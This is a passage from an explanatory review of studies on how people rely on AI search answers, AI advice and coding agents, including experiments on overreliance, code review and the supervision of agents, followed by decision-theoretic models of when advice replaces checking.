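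Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of the searches and for differences between people, and both gaps remained. However, the link between overviews and ending the session was much weaker for searches that began with a question word, partly because people often stopped after those searches even without an overview. The researchers could not adjust for how simple an answer each person needed. They also collected the results pages in April, so some people may have seen a different page when they searched in March.

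### Hiding the summaries at random

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the effect of the overviews with a browser extension that removed them for a random group of users. The extension moved the other results up to fill the gap, and hardly anyone noticed a change. The main comparison covered 770 people in the United States and 70,132 searches in January and February 2026. By then, about 42% of searches triggered an overview.

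| Searches that triggered an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on unpaid links to other websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |

The two groups behaved much alike on searches that did not trigger an overview, so the overviews must have reduced the clicks. Clicks fell by 38%, or 39.8% in revised figures from a later article by Agarwal and Sen. The drop came almost entirely from searches with the overview at the top of the page. Overviews lower down made no difference, although Google may place them there for different kinds of questions.

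Hiding the overviews did not change how many searches people made or how satisfied they were with Google. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the overviews reduced visits to websites without measurably improving the search experience. But a survey about two weeks of searching might not detect a few seconds saved on each search, and the experiment did not test whether people found correct answers.

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at *The Washington Post* that tested whether AI answers led people to stop earlier. It covered searches of the newspaper's archive by 37,561 readers in October and November 2024. A random group received an AI answer, with links to up to five articles, above the usual results. These readers were 21 percentage points less likely to click a conventional result, 14 points more likely to open a cited article, and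 11 points more likely to search again without opening anything. About 21% of searches ended the session in both groups.

The readers with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened 6% more articles in total. They also encountered a wider range of topics if the AI answers are counted, although the researchers could not tell whether a reader had read an answer or scrolled past it.

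The evidence that AI answers reduce clicks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make people stop searching. Whether people stop may also depend on why they searched. An answer may lead a news reader to ask something else, whereas a person who wanted a single fact has no reason to continue.

### Asking about a video instead of watching it

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) recorded both what people watched and what they answered, so it could measure whether they ended up with the right answer, which clicks do not show. In each of three rounds, 917 participants answered three questions on a topic such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. They had three videos, and each answer was in one of them. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI with access to them. In the last round, the AI gave some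 of its users plausible but wrong answers.

People without the AI watched the segment containing the answer for 75% of questions. Those with the AI asked it without watching the segment for 42% of questions, and watched the segment without asking the AI for 26%. They also relied on the AI more as the rounds went on. Between the first and third rounds, the number who watched the segment without asking the AI fell by 10% for videos of under a minute and 6% for longer ones. The number who went straight to the AI rose by 15% for the shorter videos and 17% for the longer ones.

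The table gives the share of correct answers for the longer videos, which lasted one to five minutes.

| | Watched the segment | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86% | 50% |
| AI gave right answers | 93% | 85% |
| AI gave wrong answers | 81% | About 20% |

When the AI was right, people who skipped the segment did almost as well as people who watched it without AI (85% compared with 86%). Access to a helpful AI also reduced the time people took by about 10% with short videos and 25% with longer ones. In the third round, the reduction for longer videos reached 37%. Skipping the video was reasonable as long as the AI was reliable.

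When the AI was wrong, participants answered 60% of the questions about longer videos without watching the relevant segment. Overall, they got roughly 44% right, a lower share than people without AI got right on questions whose segment they had not watched. Yet participants' average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no AI, a helpful one or a misleading one.

Some participants became suspicious. With short videos, people asked the AI and then watched the segment for 15.7% of answers when the AI was misleading, compared with 7.9% when it was helpful. These people may have been more careful to begin with, so the table cannot show how much the others would have gained from watching. The AI had also been right for two rounds before it failed, like the aid in the simulated life-support plant, and people might have checked more often if its record had been worse.

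*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports that participants in its experiments researched products faster with an AI search tool than with a traditional search engine. They were about as accurate when the tool was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. In the experiments in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people given an AI overview were less likely than people given ten plain links to correctly answer questions on subjects such as melatonin, but they were no less confident.

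AI does not always save time. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people looked for live events. Those who had only a chat interface searched for longer and were less satisfied with both the search and the event they chose. Some kept asking the AI for a long time, hoping to find something they liked. A list may suit this task better because people can compare many options at a glance.

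### Deciding when to stop

A web search rarely has an obvious end, since there is nearly always another page to open. In the test-operate-test-exit loop, a person exits once the situation matches the goal, which for a search is knowing enough to act. How much is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, so a person choosing a film can stop sooner than one checking whether two medicines are safe together. Stopping is part of action regulation because the person has to set a standard, judge their progress against it and decide whether another search is worth the effort.

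A searcher has to judge their own knowledge, whereas the oven technician can compare a thermometer reading with a target temperature. A fluent answer may make the searcher feel that they know enough when they don't. They can also stop searching without an answer and accept that they don't know.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on declining to answer, with 3,132 participants in total. Everyone received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask it.

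A later experiment with 812 people added payment and a confidence rating. Half of the participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money when they withheld an answer.

| | No AI, unpaid | AI available, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI available, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers withheld | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Correct answers | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
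| Average confidence (0–100) | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

Paying people made them ask the AI slightly less often and answer more accurately, but they still almost never withheld an answer. People with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right in total, so some must have accepted wrong answers from the AI to questions they could have answered correctly themselves.

Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Judging by the figures, paid participants lost about six cents per question with the AI and about one cent without it, so both groups would have done better by declining every question.

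Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. Their results could also mean that the threshold stays the same and the AI makes people overestimate how much they know. Under this payment rule, someone who believes an answer has a 74% chance of being right should give it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing how often people withhold answers at the same level of confidence, as Green and Chen compared decisions at the same perceived risk. A warning about the AI's errors might correct overconfidence, but it would do less for someone willing to answer on weak evidence.

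In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as it does on a search page. Among paid participants, withholding fell from 39% without the AI to 7% with it, and correct answers fell from 27% to 14%.

These experiments measure how people respond to wrong advice, not how often AI misleads them. Newer models the researchers tried often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly. If a model is usually right, people have good reason to withhold fewer answers. The researchers did not record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere. People looking up a film detail for a small payment may accept an answer more readily than they would if a mistake had serious consequences.

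### A summary before or after its sources

The order in which people read information may also affect what they conclude, as it may have with risk scores in child protection meetings. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal et al., 2026) tested this with AI summaries of customer reviews on Amazon. The 278 participants considered buying four products for a friend. For each product, they read the description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers edited the summaries to make them positive or negative and chose positive or negative reviews, so the summary and reviews sometimes conflicted.

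The summary moved people's opinion of the product by about 0.9 points in its own direction when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews. A misleading summary at the top of a page may therefore do limited harm to people who go on to read the reviews. Everyone in this experiment read them, but many people who see an AI Overview open none of the results below it.

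Participants also underestimated the summary's influence in about 28% of cases, ranking the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. Telling people to distrust summaries might not help much, because these participants already preferred the reviews.

Putting the summary last would reduce its influence but also make it much less convenient, since people would have to go through the reviews first. The choices in the experiment had no right answers, so it cannot show which order leads to better decisions. The edited summaries were also more one-sided than most real ones, and people spending their own money might read more carefully.

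### Making an answer easier to check

People can verify an AI answer only if they can find its sources. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI overviews for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 of the overviews, about 9%, cited no source. The questions that received overviews without sources were longer on average than the others. A second search may not provide an independent check, because it can produce another AI summary. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people check a chatbot's answers, gave participants a button that opened Google's results without a summary.

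Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check an answer. They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had another AI's explanation of whether the answer was right.

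| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Correct judgements overall | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated from the two rows above) | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |

Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, because people with the AI explanation accepted nearly all the right answers, which made up for many of the errors they missed. If most answers are right and errors do little harm, the explanation saves time with little downside. It is a poor choice when the goal is to catch errors. The three paragraphs saved 13 seconds per judgement without making people worse at catching errors, probably because readers still had to compare the answer with the source themselves.

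The researchers prompted the AI that wrote the explanations to justify each answer, although it sometimes disputed incorrect ones. An AI that argued both for and against an answer might mislead people less. When an answer summarised several parts of an article, people with the full text were the most accurate, although their advantage over people with the paragraphs could be due to chance.

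## Programmers supervising coding agents

A coding agent is an AI program that takes a goal in ordinary language, edits a software project's files, runs the code and tries again if something fails. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Programmers who use an agent spend less time writing and testing code themselves. They state a goal, may approve the agent's steps, and judge the result.

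### One small feature, written in two ways

Suppose a program has to calculate what each club member owes by adding up approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used a similar task. The table compares how a programmer might write the club program alone and with an agent. "Learns" marks the steps where the programmer has to work out how the code behaves.

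| Stage | Writing the code | Supervising an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Reads the requirements and decides what each kind of charge does to the total (learns) | Describes the feature or pastes in the requirements |
| Composing | Writes a rule for each kind of charge (learns) | Approves the agent's plan or steps, or lets it run |
| First errors | Sees a wrong total and traces the cause (learns) | Waits while the agent finds and fixes errors |
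| Testing | Thinks of cases that might go wrong and tries them (learns) | Sees that the tests pass, and may read the code or try a case (may learn) |

A programmer working alone goes through many small test-operate-test-exit loops. With an agent, they keep only the outermost loop, in which they compare the finished feature with the goal. They can still learn how the code works by reading it, but they can also finish the task without reading it.

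Supervising a coding agent instead of writing the code saves time, and a programmer who has built many similar features may learn little from building another. But the agent may misunderstand a requirement. For example, a programmer who writes the code for refunds has to decide how a refund affects the total, while a supervisor may never think about it.

### How people decide what to check

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight students and four working professionals, about times when they had accepted its output without much checking. The participants used AI for programming, writing and study.

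The programmers checked the AI's work selectively. They looked more closely when a mistake would matter, when they had time, when the task interested them and when they were less confident in the AI. One participant checked its work at first, then stopped after deciding the AI was doing a good job. Checking selectively in these ways can be a sensible way to divide limited effort.

Participants often checked only surface signs, such as whether the program ran or the output looked plausible. One participant would ask an agent to build something, try a few functions and carry on without reading the code. Participants could also stay busy without evaluating anything, for example by repeatedly saying that something did not work and asking the agent to fix it.

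Some of these lapses were deliberate. One participant knew about the habit and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others noticed a lapse only afterwards, such as when an AI cited an article that did not exist. A reminder to check might help people who don't notice their lapses, but those who lapse deliberately already know they should check. The interviews cannot measure how common unnoticed lapses are, because people can report only the ones they later discovered.

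### Checks that miss the defect

The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed the task's automatic checks. In the remaining two, its code passed the checks but contained a defect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

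Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%) for which the researchers had results. Most of those who missed a defect had done some extra checking.

| How far participants got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

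Participants fixed another two defects without such a targeted check.

In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds. A member with a €50 charge and a €50 refund should owe nothing, but the code would give €50. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, and testing a cancelled charge would not. The participant had to test a refund or read the relevant code. As with the readings people needed to open in the life-support plant, someone can do many checks and still omit the necessary one. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of an error but did not recognise what it meant.

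Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. They rated it at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time went into the repair itself.

Programming skill helped more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

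A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with failed checks, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. This is weak evidence because those 11 tasks came from only six people. The effect of an early failure lasted longer in the simulated life-support plant.

The 39% is not an estimate of what programmers catch at work. The rate ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for the refund error, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but they were better at recognising what the checks revealed.

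### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

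Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Suppose an agent's seventh step is wrong. A new user who approves each step can correct the mistake by refusing that step, without interrupting the agent. An experienced user who lets the agent run can correct it by watching and interrupting the agent at that step.

People who stop approving each step may give up less protection than it seems. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most requests are probably harmless, so the 97% alone does not prove that people are careless. But in an experiment where 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

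The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing step-by-step approval with an automated check, which had blocked 89% of the same commands. It began making this change for most individual and team plans in August 2026, so the earlier figures on approvals describe the product under its old default settings.

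Interrupting a coding agent works only if the programmer is watching and the damage is slow or reversible. A programmer can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong file and restore the old version, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it.

More interruptions could also be a sign of less control. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes. Their turns may also last longer. If they last twice as long, interrupting 9% of them means slightly fewer interruptions per minute than interrupting 5% of the shorter ones. And people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

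Users interrupt coding agents for several reasons, not only to correct them. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

To tell a change of strategy from a loss of control, researchers would need to know what share of the agent's mistakes users catch, and whether they catch them in time. They could plant harmless mistakes in the same users' sessions over several months, keeping the tasks similar in difficulty. Experienced users would have changed strategy if they approved fewer steps but caught as many mistakes in time, and would have lost some control if they interrupted more but caught fewer. Researchers should also count refused steps together with interruptions, and record which files users open while the agent works.

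### Doubled output and thinner review

Programmers on a team have another chance to catch an agent's mistakes. A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change becomes part of the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this review process at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

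| | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target after ten months. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. The exact effect of the tools is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5, less than the full doubling.

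The number of pull requests grew faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on roughly three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may have read those pull requests carefully, but an approval without comment doesn't show whether they did.

Code review has also become less detailed elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. Longer changes could account for part of this drop. Humans still reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for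 changes made with AI.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. The results do not show that this removes the difficulty of handling many changes.

### Do reversals measure quality?

Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found that reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. That share would probably have risen if reviewers had suddenly started letting through many serious defects, so the fall is some evidence against a sharp drop in quality.

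A low revert rate is weak evidence of good quality, because somebody has to notice a defect before they can undo it. The refund error would appear only when a member received a refund, and the member might be the first to notice. Even then, a programmer might correct the one wrong line instead of removing the whole feature, and the correction would not count as a revert. A low revert rate also doesn't show whether working code is hard to maintain.

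Rapid growth in the number of changes can also make the failure rate look lower than it is. Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes in one month and revert 20 of them the next month, when they submit 1,500. The reverts equal 1.3% of the second month's changes, but 2% of the first month's changes failed.

He and colleagues therefore also looked at bug fixes. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers each submitted 2.6 times as many fixes as without AI, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults or new ones. In the week after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was more likely to submit a fix in the same part of the company's code, but the likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by about as much. This suggests that developers were busier in general, not just with repairs. However, the researchers could not link each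 fix to the change that caused the fault.

A company could measure quality more directly by having experienced programmers inspect a random sample of accepted changes without knowing who or what wrote them. It could also trace each failure in production to the change that caused it. When review is cursory, fewer colleagues also learn how the new code works, and neither method would measure that loss.

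### Understanding code that an AI wrote

The programmer who submitted the code may not know how it works either. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Each person wrote one short piece of code alone, produced another with an AI chatbot and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in the first two pieces and in a ready-made solution to the third, and asked the participants to find them. The participants did not know about this test beforehand.

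| | Own code | Code produced with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to produce it | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

People understood code they had produced with AI less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than code they had never seen. On a measure combining speed and accuracy, they needed about 22% less time per error in their own code than in the AI-assisted code (p = 0.043). Memory explains some of the difference. Participants said they had recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Five also said that the mistakes they had made while programming taught them where to look. Programmers don't learn this when an agent fixes its own mistakes.

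These participants used a chatbot and had to put its code into the program themselves, so they may have learned more than they would have with an agent. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *(Im)Paired Programming* by randomly assigning 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Afterwards, without seeing their code, the students answered questions about it, such as what a function did or what would happen if a line changed.

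Students with the agent built a better first version in less time than the chatbot group, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. Both groups then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help, and neither did measurably better. The agent group had better code to start from but understood it less, and the two effects seem to have cancelled out. The chatbot group did better after adjustment for the quality of the first version.

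Students' understanding also varied with how they accepted the agent's changes. Seven students who approved changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 62% for six who let changes through by typing the next request. Both groups were small, and the first already knew more about web programming. The first group's average was still lower than the chatbot group's.

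Researchers looked for deskilling in colonoscopy. AI could also affect programmers' skills, as well as their understanding of a particular program, because they learn new skills through the code they write. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In another experiment, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an AI assistant raised scores on tests taken without it, mainly among people who asked it to explain concepts. People chose how to use the AI in both experiments, so those who asked for explanations may have already been keener to learn.

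Whether lower understanding matters depends on the size of the code and when someone returns to it. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people saved about ten minutes of programming and later spent 30 seconds longer looking for errors, though they also missed more of them. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a short piece of code that is easy to test. But participants worked on single functions and returned to them within the same session. A programmer repairing a large system months later might have to search hundreds of functions that nobody has read, and could lose far more time than the agent saved.

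## A model of when advice replaces checking

Programmers who use coding agents tend to check the code more closely when a mistake would matter and when they have time. Economists analyse such choices with the theory of rational inattention, which goes back to Christopher Sims. In this theory, people gather more information only while they expect the benefit to outweigh the time and effort it takes. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues that explains overreliance on AI in this way, with people weighing the effort of verifying an answer against the ease of accepting it.

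The same reasoning can explain why a tool sometimes makes people check more. Advice changes how likely the user thinks a fault is, which affects whether a check is worth the effort.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an operator has to decide whether a machine has a fault. Either error, missing a fault or repairing a sound machine, costs L. A check costs c and reveals whether there is a fault.

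Let p be the probability of a fault, given what the operator knows. Without a check, the operator does best to choose the likelier answer, which is wrong with probability r, the smaller of p and 1 − p. A check is worth its cost when

r × L > c

If an error costs 100 and a check costs 20, the operator checks when r is above 20%, which is when p is between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, they are sure enough to decide without checking. Advice replaces checking if it moves p out of the range and prompts checking if it moves p into it.

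### An aid that replaces checking

In the first example, a fault is 50% likely. Guessing would cost the operator 50 on average and checking costs 20, so they check every time and make no errors.

The operator then gets an aid that is right 90% of the time, whichever answer it gives. The probability of a fault is now 90% when the aid reports one and 10% when it doesn't, and both are outside the range in which checking is worthwhile. Trusting the aid leads to an average loss of 10, compared with 20 for a check. The operator stops checking, and the error rate rises from 0 to 10%.

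The operator makes worse decisions but is better off overall. This happens without bias or misplaced trust, because the operator knows how often the aid is wrong and accepts the errors to save effort.

If the aid were right 79% of the time, the operator would check every case and make no errors. If it were right 81% of the time, the operator would stop checking and make errors in 19% of cases. Further improvements to the aid would then reduce the errors.

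The operator benefits only if they judge the aid's accuracy about right. If they believe it is 90% accurate when it is really 70% accurate, they stop checking, make worse decisions, and lose 30 on average instead of 20.

### An alarm that prompts checking

In the second example, a fault is only 5% likely. The average loss from ignoring the possibility is 5, so the operator never checks and misses every fault.

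The operator then gets an alarm that catches 90% of faults and goes off for 7% of fault-free machines. Among 10,000 machines, 500 have a fault. The alarm goes off for 450 of these and for 665 of the 9,500 fault-free machines. When the alarm goes off, the probability of a fault is 450 out of 1,115, or about 40%, which is inside the range, so the operator checks. When the alarm is silent, the probability is 0.6%, and the operator doesn't check. The only remaining errors are the 50 faults that the alarm missed, or 0.5% of all cases.

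| | Fault 50% likely, no aid | Fault 50% likely, with aid | Fault 5% likely, no alarm | Fault 5% likely, with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a fault before any check | 50% | 10% or 90% | 5% | 0.6% or 40% |
| Cases checked | 100% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Errors | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Average cost to the operator | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.7 |

A more accurate alarm could undo part of this improvement. If engineers reduced false alarms from 7% to 0.5%, about 90% of alarms would be real, and the operator would repair the machine after every alarm without checking. Among 10,000 machines, the operator would still miss 50 faults and would now also make about 48 unnecessary repairs. Errors would nearly double to about 1%, while the operator's average cost would fall to about 1.

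### Choosing how closely to look

In these examples, a check either reveals everything or doesn't happen. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models a person who chooses how closely to look. The world is in one of two states, such as fault or no fault, and a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Looking more closely reduces the person's uncertainty more but takes more effort, so the model subtracts λ times the expected reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, from the decision's value.

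The person looks for information only when p is between 1/(K + 1) and K/(K + 1), where K = exp(1/λ). Inside this range, they look just closely enough to be right with probability K/(K + 1), whatever p is. With K = 4, the range again runs from 20% to 80%, and a person who looks is right 80% of the time.

In the main version of the model, a machine reads one of two pieces of evidence perfectly. A negative result rules out one state, and a positive result makes that state more likely. Boyacı and colleagues prove that the machine never lowers the person's overall accuracy. The person may stop looking after seeing the machine's result, but only when they are already at least as likely to be right as they would have been after looking. In the first example, by contrast, the operator stopped when they were 90% likely to be right, although a check would have made them right every time.

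One kind of error can still become more common. Suppose K = 4 and a fault is 10% likely, so the person never looks and misses every fault. A machine then rules out a fault in 80% of cases and raises the probability of one to 50% in the other 20%. The person now looks at those uncertain cases and judges 80% of them correctly. Missed faults fall from 10% to 2% of all cases, but unnecessary repairs rise from 0 to 2%. The person also now has to make the effort of looking.

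These results assume that the person fully trusts the machine. Boyacı and colleagues also consider a person who only partly trusts it. Overall accuracy still never falls, but missed faults can now become more common, because the person does not fully accept a correct negative result.

### When correct advice worsens decisions

The guarantee of accuracy does not extend to every decision. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, studied when it holds for a broader class of costs, with any number of states and actions. In their model, the cost of gathering information is

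Φ(p) − the average of Φ over the beliefs the user may hold afterwards

Here p is the user's current belief and Φ is a measure of uncertainty, which can be any continuous concave function. The entropy cost is one example. Users choose what to look up by weighing the benefit to the decision against this cost. G(p) is the average value of the resulting decision before subtracting the cost of the information.

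Chen and colleagues prove that advice can never lower the average value of decisions if G is convex, and that some advice will lower it if G is not. Convex means that for any two beliefs p and q, and any weight t between 0 and 1,

G(tp + (1 − t)q) ≤ tG(p) + (1 − t)G(q)

The inequality matters because advice replaces a person's belief with one of several possible beliefs that average out to the original. The left-hand side is the value without advice, and the right-hand side is the average value with it.

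A second theorem says that G is always convex when there are only two possible states, whatever the actions and payoffs. The first operator example has two states and decisions still get worse, but the theorem does not cover it because a check there costs a flat 20, which does not fit the cost formula. Under the formula, a full check costs less as the user becomes surer. If a check cost 80 × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of a fault, it would cost 20 when a fault was 50% likely but only 7.2 when the aid had raised that to 90%. Trusting the aid would cost 10, so the operator would keep checking.

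The more realistic assumption probably depends on the type of check. Opening a gauge takes the same time whatever the operator believes, but thinking through the evidence may take less time when the operator has little doubt left.

With three states, correct advice can worsen decisions even under the entropy cost. Chen and colleagues give the example of a doctor who can gather diagnostic information before deciding whether to treat a patient. An AI then identifies every severe case without error.

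| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Value of treatment | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, treatment helps a little | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe, treatment helps a lot | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |

Without the AI, the doctor's investigation finds many of the severe and low-risk patients who would benefit. With the AI, the doctor treats the severe patients immediately. For everyone else, the possible benefit of treatment is now too small to justify further investigation, so the low-risk patients go untreated. The average value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300. The doctor is still better off, because they no longer spend 0.244 on gathering information.

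Advice can also draw effort towards the wrong distinctions. In another example, a user sorts cases into three important categories and one routine one. When the AI reports that a case is probably routine, the user pays more attention to the routine category and less to telling the important ones apart. The value of the decisions falls by only about 0.6%. Under the entropy cost, this cannot happen in sorting tasks with three categories or fewer, or in tasks where every category matters equally.

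Chen and colleagues show that wherever harmful advice exists, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative so that decisions first get worse and then better. They also show that making advice easier to interpret can worsen decisions, because users may then rely on it instead of investigating. These theorems establish that such harm is possible, but not how common it is. The payoffs in the examples are invented.

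### Advice that repeats what the user knows

The users in these models interpret advice correctly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) considers users who misinterpret it because they overlook how much of the AI's evidence they already have. This mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence is called correlation neglect.

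Amin and colleagues' example of a rare disease shows why independence matters. The disease affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other's judgment is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient independently, it is 83.1%.

Now suppose the AI flagged the patient only because of a test result that the doctor had already used. The AI's flag then adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who counts the result twice would believe it is 83.1%. With the operator's costs, that is above the 80% limit, so the doctor would treat the patient without another test.

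Amin and colleagues separate the value of an AI's information from the harm of misusing it. For squared error and some similar measures, they prove that

improvement from the AI = value of its new information − penalty for misusing it

The first term is the improvement an ideal user could achieve. With squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the actual user's estimate and the ideal user's. Advice makes the user worse off when the penalty exceeds the value of the new information.

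To calculate when this happens, they assume that the user estimates a quantity from normally distributed evidence. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher precision means less uncertainty. Let b be the precision of general background knowledge, h that of the user's own evidence and a that of the AI's. Let s be the share of the AI's evidence that the user already has, and let T = b + h + a. The expected squared errors are

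- 1/(b + h) for the user alone
- 1/(b + a) for the AI alone
- 1/T + 2sa/T² for a user who has the AI but neglects the overlap

If less than half of the AI's evidence is redundant (s < 1/2), the AI always helps this user. If more than half is redundant, it helps only when a is greater than (b + h)(2s − 1), so a weak AI does harm. When s is greater than 1/2 + h/(2(b + h)), the user with the AI never outperforms the better of the two working alone.

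For example, suppose b and h are both 1 and the overlap is 70%. The user alone has an expected error of 0.500. A weak AI with a precision of 0.5 could reduce this to 0.486 if the user combined the evidence correctly, but double-counting raises it to 0.512. An AI with a precision of 1 reduces the error to 0.489 despite the double-counting. The AI alone does better than the user with the AI when its precision is above about 1.06.

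Amin and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently strong AI will eventually outperform users who never learn to account for the overlap. An ideal user would always do at least as well as the AI alone, because they could add their own evidence to the AI's.

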